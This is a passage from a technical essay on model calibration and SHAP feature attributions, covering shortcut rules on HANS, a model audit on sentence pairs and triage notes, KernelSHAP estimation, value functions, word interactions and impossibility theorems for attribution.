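| the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

These rules can work well on training data. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. They trained four models on MNLI, and all four did well on ordinary test pairs. On pairs where the rules give the wrong answer, the models' accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

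Newer models did better in Delaunay's audit, but the two smallest still failed badly on one type of trap, in which the second sentence is a clause of the first but does not follow from it. The last column below covers 86 such pairs, like the one about the sleeping artist.

| Model | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI ECE | HANS accuracy | HANS ECE | Accuracy on clause traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 0.960 | 0.052 | 0.737 | 0.178 | 0.163 |
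| Tev1-0.8B | 0.867 | 0.037 | 0.677 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| d1-3B | 0.917 | 0.071 | 0.943 | 0.064 | 0.884 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.933 | 0.029 | 0.933 | 0.030 | 0.884 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.937 | 0.024 | 0.893 | 0.087 | 0.733 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.883 | 0.069 | 0.923 | 0.075 | 0.953 |
| Clef-27B | 0.923 | 0.049 | 0.923 | 0.025 | 0.895 |

Laya-421M was the most accurate of the models on e-SNLI, with a modest calibration error. A buyer with only those results would have had good reason to choose it. On HANS, its accuracy fell to 0.737 and its calibration error more than tripled.

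Both small models scored between 81% and 99% on the pairs that tested word overlap and unbroken runs of words, but only 16% and 21% on the clause traps. Scores so far below 50% suggest a systematic rule rather than random mistakes. Both models also answered "entailment" for 76% of the HANS pairs, though that answer was correct for only half.

Laya's answers were also stable. When Delaunay removed capital letters and punctuation from a mix of e-SNLI, HANS and triage items, fewer than 1% of its answers changed. Adding an irrelevant sentence changed about 3%. Neither test revealed the clause problem, because neither changes how a sentence relates to its clauses.

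The larger models largely avoided the failure. In the clearest comparison, accuracy on the clause traps rose from 21% for Tev1-0.8B to 88% for Tev1-4B, which comes from the same company and uses a network from the same family. Size does not fully explain the difference, since Nimble-9B did worse on these traps than d1-3B, which is about a third as large. HANS has also been public since 2019, so some models' training data may have included similar sentences.

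A high score on the traps does not by itself show sound reasoning, either. When Delaunay asked Gemma4-8B to write out its probabilities and the words behind its answer, it got 98% of the clause traps right, mostly because it rarely answered "entailment". It gave that answer for only 22% of all the pairs, and it was right on only 43% of the pairs where entailment was the correct answer.

### The same wrong answer from five configurations

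Agreement between different models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Delaunay tested eleven configurations, each a model combined with a way of querying it, on a yes-or-no question about each triage note: "Does the patient require immediate care?" The notes followed a five-level emergency scale, with 100 at level 1 (needs resuscitation), 100 at levels 2 and 3 (urgent but stable) and 100 at levels 4 and 5 (minor). Five of the configurations had an accuracy of exactly 0.667.

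All five configurations answered yes for every patient at levels 1 to 3 and no for everyone else. The answer key counted only level 1 as immediate, so each configuration got 200 of the 300 notes right. The question is ambiguous, since a patient who should be seen within the hour arguably needs immediate care. The configurations agreed because they all applied the same interpretation, which differed from the key's. One of them, Gemma4-8B answering with a single letter, had a calibration error of 0.333, the same as a model that is certain of every answer and wrong on a third of them.

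Delaunay then rewrote the question to ask whether the patient needed level 1 resuscitation rather than urgent or routine care. With the new version, the five configurations he tested, all with at least 3 billion parameters, stopped answering yes for urgent patients, and their accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points. Tev1-4B went from 0.667 to 0.887. Assuming it still answered no for every minor case, its 34 remaining errors were all failures to identify patients who needed resuscitation, which is far more dangerous than treating an urgent patient too soon.

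Laya had the lowest calibration error on the original question, at 0.025, but it answered no for 85% of the notes and missed two thirds of the patients at level 1. Like the program that returns the same frequency for everyone, it gave probabilities that were about right on average but did little to identify the emergencies.

### What calibrated probabilities are good for

Even so, probabilities can help a hospital decide which notes a nurse should check. This requires wrong answers to have lower probabilities than right ones. Delaunay measured this with a score called E-AURC, which is 0 when every wrong answer ranks below every right one. On the three-way triage question, Tev1-4B got six notes wrong and scored 0.000, so its errors were among its least confident answers. A nurse who checked only the least confident answers would have caught most or all of the errors.

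The ranking was much worse where the models used a shortcut. On HANS, the score was 0.084 for Laya and 0.136 for Tev1-0.8B, compared with 0.010 to 0.040 for the larger models. This is expected of a model that follows a wrong rule, since it can be just as confident when the rule fails as when it works.

Miscalibration is often easy to repair. Temperature scaling reduced Tev1-0.8B's calibration error on HANS from 0.189 to 0.037. Platt scaling, a related method that fits a simple curve from raw scores to probabilities, reduced Laya's from 0.178 to 0.050. Some of the miscalibration was also harmless. Clef-27B got all 300 triage notes right on the three-way question and still had an ECE of 0.073, because its average probability was only about 0.93. For the models with at least 4 billion parameters, temperature scaling reduced calibration error on triage to 0.015 or less.

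These repairs depended on labelled examples from the same test set. Delaunay fitted each correction on four fifths of the items and applied it to the rest, so the corrections for HANS came from data that already contained the traps. A hospital that doesn't know about a shortcut has no such examples. Temperature scaling also doesn't change the chosen answer. After the correction, Tev1-0.8B would still get about a third of the HANS pairs wrong, though with more suitable probabilities.

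Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, went further and argued that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. They trained five older language models on eight classification tasks and counted a prediction as shortcut-driven if its highest-scoring words were also strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. When the task was to judge whether sentences were grammatical, the best-calibrated model also had the highest share of such predictions, but the pattern did not hold within every task. The method would also count "awesome" as a shortcut in a positive review, although the word is a good reason to call the review positive. The study is stronger evidence that calibration and reliance on simple cues can occur together than that one causes the other.

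### Confidence in general-purpose language models

Users of chatbots and other language models that write text often get a confidence level by asking the model for it, and the stated level can be too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how likely their answers were to be right. Their average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

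The gap depended on difficulty, with most models underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on hard logic problems. In one task, the models had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached. When the guess had to fall within a year of the truth, the models stated 34% confidence on average, but the real probability was about 10%. Models trained to reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on this task overall, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

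A model's stated confidence can also stay nearly constant while its accuracy changes. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, predict acute kidney injury for 300 hospital patients. They tried four kinds of prompt, some with worked examples or hints from another model. Accuracy ranged from 49%, no better than a coin toss, to 75%, while average confidence stayed between 0.856 and 0.939. A hospital that took steady confidence as a good sign would have approved even the least accurate version. Within each kind of prompt, confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers.

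Dasula and colleagues then replaced the stated confidence with an estimate from a separate program, which compared the features Qwen named as important with the SHAP scores of a conventional model for the same patient. This reduced the ECE from 0.254 to 0.080. A simpler version lowered the ECE further, to 0.043, but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.551, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.710 for the first version.

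Another approach is to ask the same question many times and treat the level of agreement as confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models. The answers came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who each collected 50 per question. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed with each other less often and were slightly more accurate. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, so the errors did not come from one person's prompt or from bad luck.

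In Ding's data, agreement still correlated positively with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a larger difference among agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Agents were 82% to 87% accurate, depending on the model, on tasks where they took at most two different sequences of steps, and 41% to 65% accurate where they took four or more. Part of this difference arises because easy tasks tend to produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers. On hard tasks, 52 of 61 consistent results were marked wrong, but about 30% of those marks were scoring mistakes, so roughly 36 were actually wrong.

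Trying to disrupt a model's answer may reveal more than repeating the question. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) added distracting text to the inputs of six language models and adjusted the models' confidence based on how much their outputs changed. Across seven classification tests, this cut the average ECE from 23% to 7%. However, the method can detect a wrong rule only if the distraction disturbs it, so "Droop means immediate" would go undetected unless someone thought to add a sentence about droop.

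More recent calibration methods still have trouble with new data. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give better confidence estimates before and after they reason about a problem. Training on mathematics questions also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but noticeable errors remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method with a mathematical guarantee that holds as long as the new questions resemble the ones used for calibration. When the researchers calibrated on one group of languages and tested on another, the guarantee no longer applied, though the method's error was still lower than that of the models' raw probabilities (0.08 compared with 0.14).

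## How SHAP divides a prediction among words

A model's confidence is one number for the whole input. SHAP divides that number among the words, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) illustrate the rule in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If we know the profit for every possible set of employees, we can calculate how much each person adds to each set of colleagues, then average those amounts to get that person's share. In SHAP, the words are the employees and the model's output is the profit.

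### The Shapley formula

Suppose a note has n words, and S is any set of them. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when word i joins S. The first bracket is a weight. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of these changes.

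The weights are based on an imagined process that adds the words to an empty note one at a time, in random order. The weight of S is the probability that the words added before word i are exactly those in S. A word's score is therefore the average change in the output when that word is added.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, considered all methods that explain an output as a sum of scores. They proved that only the Shapley values have three properties together:

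- Local accuracy: the scores, plus the output for an empty note, add up to the output for the full note.
- Missingness: a word that isn't in the note scores zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whichever other words are present, its score does not fall.

Shapley values also give equal scores to two words that contribute equally to every set, and zero to a word that never changes the output.

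These properties are a good reason to prefer one way of dividing the output, but they hold for any value function, including a badly chosen one. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing properties relative to the value function with properties relative to the model.

### Estimating the scores from a sample

An exact calculation requires the model's output for every combination of words. The stroke note from Delaunay's audit has 44 words, which makes more than 17 trillion combinations. At about 0.13 seconds each, Tev1-4B would need over 70,000 years. Chen and colleagues describe fast exact methods for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, but for most models a program has to estimate the scores from a sample of the combinations.

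KernelSHAP does this by regression. It represents each combination by a list of ones and zeros, with zᵢ = 1 if word i stays and zᵢ = 0 if it goes. It runs the model on the sampled combinations and then finds the scores for which φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ comes closest to the outputs, measured by weighted squared error. A combination that keeps k words has the weight

π(k) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

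where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the combinations with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty note and the full note, which in practice means that the fitted sum must match the model's output on both. The remaining weight falls mostly on very small and very large combinations. In a 44-word note, all the one-word combinations together have about 11 times the weight of all the 22-word combinations.

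Delaunay used 512 combinations for each explanation. As a check, he explained ten inputs using different numbers of combinations and compared the word rankings with those from 1,024. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.84 for multiple-choice questions and 0.81 for yes-or-no questions with 512 combinations, and 0.67 and 0.63 with 128. The model always returned the same output for the same text, so the differences came from the sampling. Small gaps between words, such as 0.128 for "sudden" and 0.124 for "emergency" on the stroke note, may therefore be due to sampling alone.

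Models that write text add another source of randomness. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that local accuracy can fail if a program runs such a model again each time it needs the output for a combination. The calculation uses each combination's output several times, and terms that should cancel do not if those outputs differ. Reusing the first output for each combination restores local accuracy, but the scores then describe only one set of random outputs.

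LIME also fits a weighted sum to sampled combinations, but it weights the combinations differently. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to describe a model near a single input, so combinations that keep most of the words count for more. Delaunay's version also included a penalty that shrinks large scores. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's designers chose its settings by rule of thumb and that these settings do not produce Shapley values. As a result, LIME scores need not add up to the model's output.

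Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 runs of the model, one for the full note and one for each deletion. It measures only what a word adds when it comes last in an ordering. Its scores also need not add up to the total being divided. Naudot and colleagues give the example of two features that produce an output of 1 together and 0 otherwise. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the two scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1.

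### What it means for a word to be absent

Every method that removes words needs some way to run the model without them. Sarpong and Commey describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. The main options are:

| Value function | What replaces the absent features | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The remaining text may be ungrammatical or have a different meaning |
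| Masking | A placeholder token | The model may never have seen the placeholder in training |
| Baseline | Values from one reference input | The choice of reference can be arbitrary |
| Marginal average | Values from other records, whatever features remain | The mixtures may be impossible |
| Conditional average | Values that are likely given the features that remain | The averages are hard to estimate, and features the model ignores can receive credit |

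Deleting words, the method used in Delaunay's audit, can reverse the meaning of a note. Suppose a sound classifier returns 0.95 for "immediate" when a note reports droop and 0.05 when it reports "no droop" or doesn't mention droop. For a note that says "no droop", the Shapley calculation also includes the version with "no" deleted, for which the classifier returns 0.95. As a result, "droop" scores +0.45 and "no" scores −0.45. A nurse who sees the positive score on "droop" might conclude that the classifier missed the negation, even though it handled the negation correctly.

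Replacing a word with a placeholder can itself change a model's output. Delaunay took pairs of sentences, either deleted the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest or replaced them with placeholders, and measured the average fall in Tev1-0.8B's probability for its original answer. Deletion lowered it by 0.66 and placeholders by 0.58. When he chose the words at random, deletion lowered it by 0.20 and placeholders by 0.30, which suggests that the placeholders themselves were affecting the output.

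A baseline is simple to use with tables of data, but even a neutral-looking one can change the scores. Chen and colleagues describe a model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the baseline for all three. Gender contributes nothing to the prediction for a man if the table codes men as 0, but contributes −10 to the same prediction if it codes men as 1. Averaging over several records avoids depending on one baseline. For example, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, explained language models' predictions about loans by filling in absent features from five representative records. With 21 features, each explanation needed about 440 runs of the model.

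There are two common ways to average. If f is the model, x the input and X a record drawn from the data, they are:

- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal version keeps the values of the features in S and draws values for the rest without regard to them. The conditional version draws those values only from records that match the features in S. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give the same result only when the features are independent, and the words in a medical note are not independent.

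The difference can determine whether an attribution exposes a shortcut. Suppose the classifier that looks only for the registration desk's code "R1" returns 0.95 when the code is there and 0.05 otherwise. Half the notes contain both "R1" and "unresponsive", and the other half contain neither. The average output is then 0.50, so SHAP divides 0.45 among the words of a note that contains both.

With the marginal average, "R1" scores 0.45 and "unresponsive" scores 0. With the conditional average, each scores 0.225, so half the credit goes to a sensible clinical word that the classifier never uses. This happens because every note that contains "unresponsive" also contains "R1", so learning that a note contains "unresponsive" raises the expected output.

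Chen and colleagues cite a real case of this, a model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance because it correlated with features the model did use, such as arm circumference. They consider this behavior useful in some applications, since it can reveal that a lender's model depends on a protected characteristic through correlated features. They recommend marginal values for learning which features the model's formula uses, and conditional values for learning what information its output depends on. If the hospital wants to know what drove the output, marginal values are usually better.

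Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but proposed estimating it as if the features were independent, which gives the marginal average. Users who read only the definition could misinterpret their SHAP scores.

Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, tested how correlation between features affects importance rankings. They simulated data with 50 features and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of those features plus noise. They then trained four kinds of model and compared the rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the true weights, repeating the experiment 500 times. When the features were independent, the rankings matched the true order almost perfectly. When the median correlation between features was only about 0.20, typical agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative.

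Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods are unreliable on realistic data. But they compared the methods' results with the process that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. When features are correlated, a model can predict well with weights that differ from the true ones, and a faithful explanation would show the model's weights. Their simulation is therefore better evidence against using SHAP to learn about the world than against using it to describe a model.

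### The scores explain the confidence

Because of local accuracy, the SHAP scores of a note and its predicted probability are tied together:

probability for the full note = probability for the empty note + sum of the word scores

For the stroke note, the model gave a probability of 0.987, and the five highest KernelSHAP scores add up to 0.657. The remaining 0.330 must come from the scores of the other 39 words and the probability the model gives an empty note.

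A confident prediction must have scores with a large total, unless the model was already confident about the empty note. The hospital's argument treats confidence and attributions as independent evidence, but only the way the total is divided among the words adds information beyond the confidence.

The SHAP formula doesn't include the correct answer. For example, the classifier returned 0.95 for every ambulance patient, even at the hospital where that was far too high. SHAP divides up the 0.95, minus the baseline, in the same way whether or not a patient needs immediate care, so the scores don't reflect the overconfidence. Researchers usually use the prediction itself as the value function. Chen and colleagues mention that researchers can use the model's error instead, in which case the correct answer does affect the scores.

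SHAP values also depend on whether the model's output is expressed as a probability or as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and they keep growing as p approaches 1. The probability itself barely moves near 0 or 1, even when the evidence changes a lot. Delaunay gives the example of a fall in log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, which lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

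Delaunay therefore also ran KernelSHAP on the log-odds, reusing the outputs he already had. On the stroke note, the top five words became "droop" (1.09), "slurred" (1.07), "sudden" (1.01), "ambulance" (0.89) and "emergency" (0.83). "Ambulance" fell from second to fourth and "droop" rose from fifth to first, although neither the model nor the note had changed. A reader who saw only the log-odds version would have thought better of the classifier.

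### Two rules with identical word scores

Even exact Shapley values lose information about how words combine to affect a prediction. For example, two classifiers might use only the same two words. The OR classifier returns 0.95 if either word is present, while the AND classifier returns 0.95 only if both are. Each returns 0.05 otherwise.

| Words present | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
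| First only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Suppose a note contains both words. There are only two orders in which they can arrive, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes. Under OR, a word adds 0.90 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second. Under AND, it adds nothing if it arrives first and 0.90 if it arrives second:

- OR: φ = ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.95) = 0.45
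- AND: φ = ½ × (0.05 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45

Both words score 0.45 under both rules, and the sums are correct, since 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.95. But deleting one word leaves the OR classifier's output at 0.95 and lowers the AND classifier's to 0.05.

If the words are "droop" and "slurred", the OR rule is the sound one, because either sign alone is reason to suspect a stroke. The AND classifier would not flag a patient with facial droop and normal speech, who could then be left in the waiting room. Yet when a note reports both signs, the two classifiers return the same confidence and the same SHAP scores, which highlight the same words a nurse would underline.

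An interaction term can tell the rules apart. For two words, it is

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

This is zero if the effect of the two words together equals the sum of their separate effects. For the two classifiers, it gives

- OR: 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90
- AND: 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = +0.90

A negative value means the words are redundant, and a positive value means each word adds more to the prediction when the other is present. In longer notes, the Shapley interaction index averages the same calculation over different sets of surrounding words.

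Leave-one-out also distinguishes these two rules. It scores each word 0 under OR and 0.90 under AND, but words that the classifier ignores score 0 too. LIME's scores fall between those of SHAP and leave-one-out because it gives more weight to versions close to the full note. If the full note has a weight of 1, each one-word version 0.5 and the empty note 0.1, with no penalty on large scores, LIME gives each word 0.18 under OR and 0.72 under AND.

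An experiment in Lundberg and Lee's original paper shows the same loss of information. They told 30 people about a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither, then asked them to divide the score of a patient with both between the two symptoms. The answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME. SHAP gives each symptom 1 point, the average of +5 when it is added first and −3 when it is added second. A model that added one point per symptom would produce the same SHAP values. Someone who saw only those values could not know that curing the patient's cough would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5.

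### Recovering rules that a researcher planted

Nobody knows the exact rule a classifier applies to ordinary notes, so it is hard to check whether an explanation has found it. Delaunay avoided this problem by writing rules into his questions. One note, for example, describes a patient with mild sunburn and contains the out-of-place word "saffron". In the question, Delaunay instructs the model to answer "immediate" if that word appears. Other rules require either of two words, any of three words, or two words together. Without a rule, the models gave "immediate" a probability below 0.02 for these notes.

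A rule can be used to check an explanation only if the model follows it. Laya-421M, the most accurate model on ordinary sentence pairs, almost never followed the rules, while the models with at least 3 billion parameters followed them in 85% to 96% of cases. Delaunay therefore explained only outputs that had followed the rule, using six of the models and 82 to 85 explanations for each type of rule. For a rule with n trigger words, he checked the n top-ranked words, and the table shows how many of them were the planted ones.

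| Planted rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Either of two words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Any of three words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Two words together | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| One word, with a lookalike present | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

KernelSHAP found the planted words reliably, except when the note also contained a lookalike, such as "satin" for "velvet". Leave-one-out and LIME did much worse on the OR rules, as expected from the worked example. On Tev1-4B, 94% of the outputs under these rules had a probability above 0.95, so deleting one of the trigger words barely changed the output. The same thing happened on the stroke note, which is why leave-one-out ranked filler words such as "glasses" and "arrived" so highly.

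These results are good evidence that KernelSHAP can find the words behind a decision, at least when a few words decide it completely. But the two OR rows come from only 27 different notes, and rules in real data are rarely so clear-cut.

Finding the words does not reveal whether the rule is OR or AND, so Delaunay also computed interactions between words. A 44-word note has 946 pairs, too many to test thoroughly, so he took the five highest-scoring words and ran the model on all 32 combinations of them. The next table shows how often the results identified both the planted words and the type of rule.

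| Planted rule | Using probabilities | Using log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Any of three words | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Two words together | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Log-odds worked better for OR rules and probabilities for AND rules, so someone who doesn't know the type of rule can't tell which to use. Delaunay suggests first running the model on four versions of the note: with both suspected words, with each one alone and with neither. This test gave the correct sign for the interaction in 98% to 100% of cases, although he had supplied the correct pair of words.

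### Predicting a model's answers from its scores

If an explanation conveys a model's rule, it should help someone predict how the model will answer a new input. Delaunay tested this by having four other models, which he called simulators, predict Tev1-0.8B's answers to 55 notes. The simulators saw each note and a summary of the explanation, but not the planted rule. Thirty of the notes contained only some of the rule's trigger words, so predicting those answers depended on knowing how the words combined.

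| Simulator | No explanation | Word scores | Word scores and interaction signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.982 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.745 | 0.800 | 0.964 |
| Gemma4-8B | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.836 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.800 |

Word scores alone did not improve Gemma4-31B's accuracy. Adding the signs of the interactions raised it from 44 correct predictions to 54. The ten notes it newly got right each contained only one of the two words an AND rule required. Nimble-9B improved nearly as much.

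Adding the signs helped the other two simulators little or not at all. Gemma4-8B made one more correct prediction than before and Tev1-4B made one fewer, and both still got nine of the ten AND notes wrong. They had the same kind of information as the two successful simulators but did not use it. The experiment covers only 55 notes and one explained model, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

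## Proofs that attributions can misreport a model, and disagreement between methods

Delaunay's planted rules showed that KernelSHAP can find the words behind a decision when a few words determine it. The hospital's second premise is broader because it assumes the scores correctly identify what drove the output for any rule the model has learned. Two groups of researchers have proved that this assumption can fail even when the scores are computed exactly.

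### Scores and nearby inputs

People often read an attribution as a prediction about a slightly different input. If temperature has a positive score, they expect a higher temperature to raise the output further. If its score is zero, they conclude that temperature made no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked when such readings are justified. They cite Liu and colleagues, who computed Shapley values for the eligibility rules of clinical trials and concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on the trial's measured survival benefit.

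The theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for an input x add up to the model's output for x minus its average output over a set of reference inputs:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. In SHAP, this property is called local accuracy, and the baseline is the model's average output. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME and leave-one-out are not complete, so the theorems, which assume completeness and linearity, don't apply to them.

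A model with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a classifier uses only a patient's temperature, and half the reference patients have a temperature of 36.5 °C and the other half 40 °C. Completeness then requires the temperature's score to equal the model's output for a patient minus its average output for the reference patients. The table shows the probability of "immediate" from four possible models, and the resulting score for a temperature of 38 °C under each.

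| Model | 36.5 °C | 37.5 °C | 38 °C | 38.5 °C | 40 °C | Reference average | Score at 38 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Falling | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rising, then dropping | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The first three models all give temperature a score of zero. Yet raising the temperature by half a degree would raise the first model's output, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged. The fourth model behaves exactly like the first between 37.5 and 38.5 °C, but its score is 0.40. The scores depend on the outputs at 36.5 and 40 °C, which don't determine how a model responds to changes near 38 °C.

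Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of features. Choose an input, a feature and two ways the model might respond to small changes in that feature, such as rising and falling. Then choose any procedure that looks only at the scores and decides which of the two is true. Let a be its chance of being right about a rising model and b its chance of being right about a falling one, in each case for the model on which it does worst. The theorem is that

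a + b ≤ 1

for every complete and linear method. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no procedure can guarantee a better result than a coin.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by showing how to build a model with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen score. They fix the model's behaviour near the input, then adjust its output elsewhere until the average gives the required score. A model whose output rises with a feature near the input can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls, and a procedure that uses only scores must reach the same conclusion about both.

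Two conditions are necessary. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and some of the reference data must lie outside the small neighbourhood in question. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods identify a linear model's behaviour correctly.

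Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for continuous features and add that the proof would also work for features with more than a few distinct values. A word is either present or absent, so the theorem doesn't directly cover Delaunay's word scores. The OR and AND classifiers show the same problem for words, since they had identical SHAP scores but deleting one word changed only the AND classifier's output.

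The theorem is also about the worst case. Nobody chose the hospital's classifier to defeat SHAP, and ordinary training might favour models whose scores are informative, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they proved that the sign of the score is wrong about the curve's direction between 25% and 50% of the time, for a range of reference data.

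They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing on both questions. On simple tables of data, plain gradients and LIME could do better, which fits the theory because these methods focus on the model's behaviour near the input. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing.

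Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. For the patient at 38 °C, two extra runs at 37.5 and 38.5 °C would distinguish the rising, falling and flat models in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues report that repeated runs can outperform more complex attribution methods. This is partly true by definition, because they established the right answers in their tests by running each network on 20 altered copies of the input. But it is also a good reason to use the approach, since the runs directly measure what one wants to know.

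The drawback is that someone has to think of what to test. A hospital that had never noticed the registration desk's code "R1" wouldn't think to remove it from a note. An attribution that highlighted "R1" would help by suggesting that test, but could not replace it.

### A relevant feature that scores zero

A second group of proofs concerns the prediction itself. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) starts from sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if holding its features at their current values guarantees the model's answer, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

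If the classifier returns "immediate" for any sign of stroke, and a note mentions both droop and slurred speech, then "droop" and "slurred" are both relevant because each is sufficient by itself. "Glasses" is irrelevant because any sufficient set that contains it would still be sufficient without it.

One might expect relevant features to score higher than irrelevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a very small model for which the opposite is true. It has two features, each either 0 or 1, and its outputs depend on a number that its designers can choose. One choice gives:

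| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is the last row, where both features and the output are 1. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is, so feature 1 is sufficient by itself. Feature 2 isn't, because the output can be 1 or 3 when feature 2 is 1. Feature 1 is therefore relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

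SHAP needs the average output for each set of features, with all combinations equally likely:

- neither feature fixed: (−5 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0
- feature 1 fixed at 1: (1 + 1) / 2 = 1
- feature 2 fixed at 1: (3 + 1) / 2 = 2
- both fixed at 1: 1

The scores are then:

- feature 1: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 2) = 0
- feature 2: ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1

Feature 1 settled the answer but scores zero, while the feature that could not have changed the answer gets all the credit. Fixing feature 1 raises the average output by 1 if it is fixed first and lowers it by 1 if it is fixed second, so the two effects cancel. They cancel only because of the outputs in the top two rows, where feature 1 differs from its value in this input.

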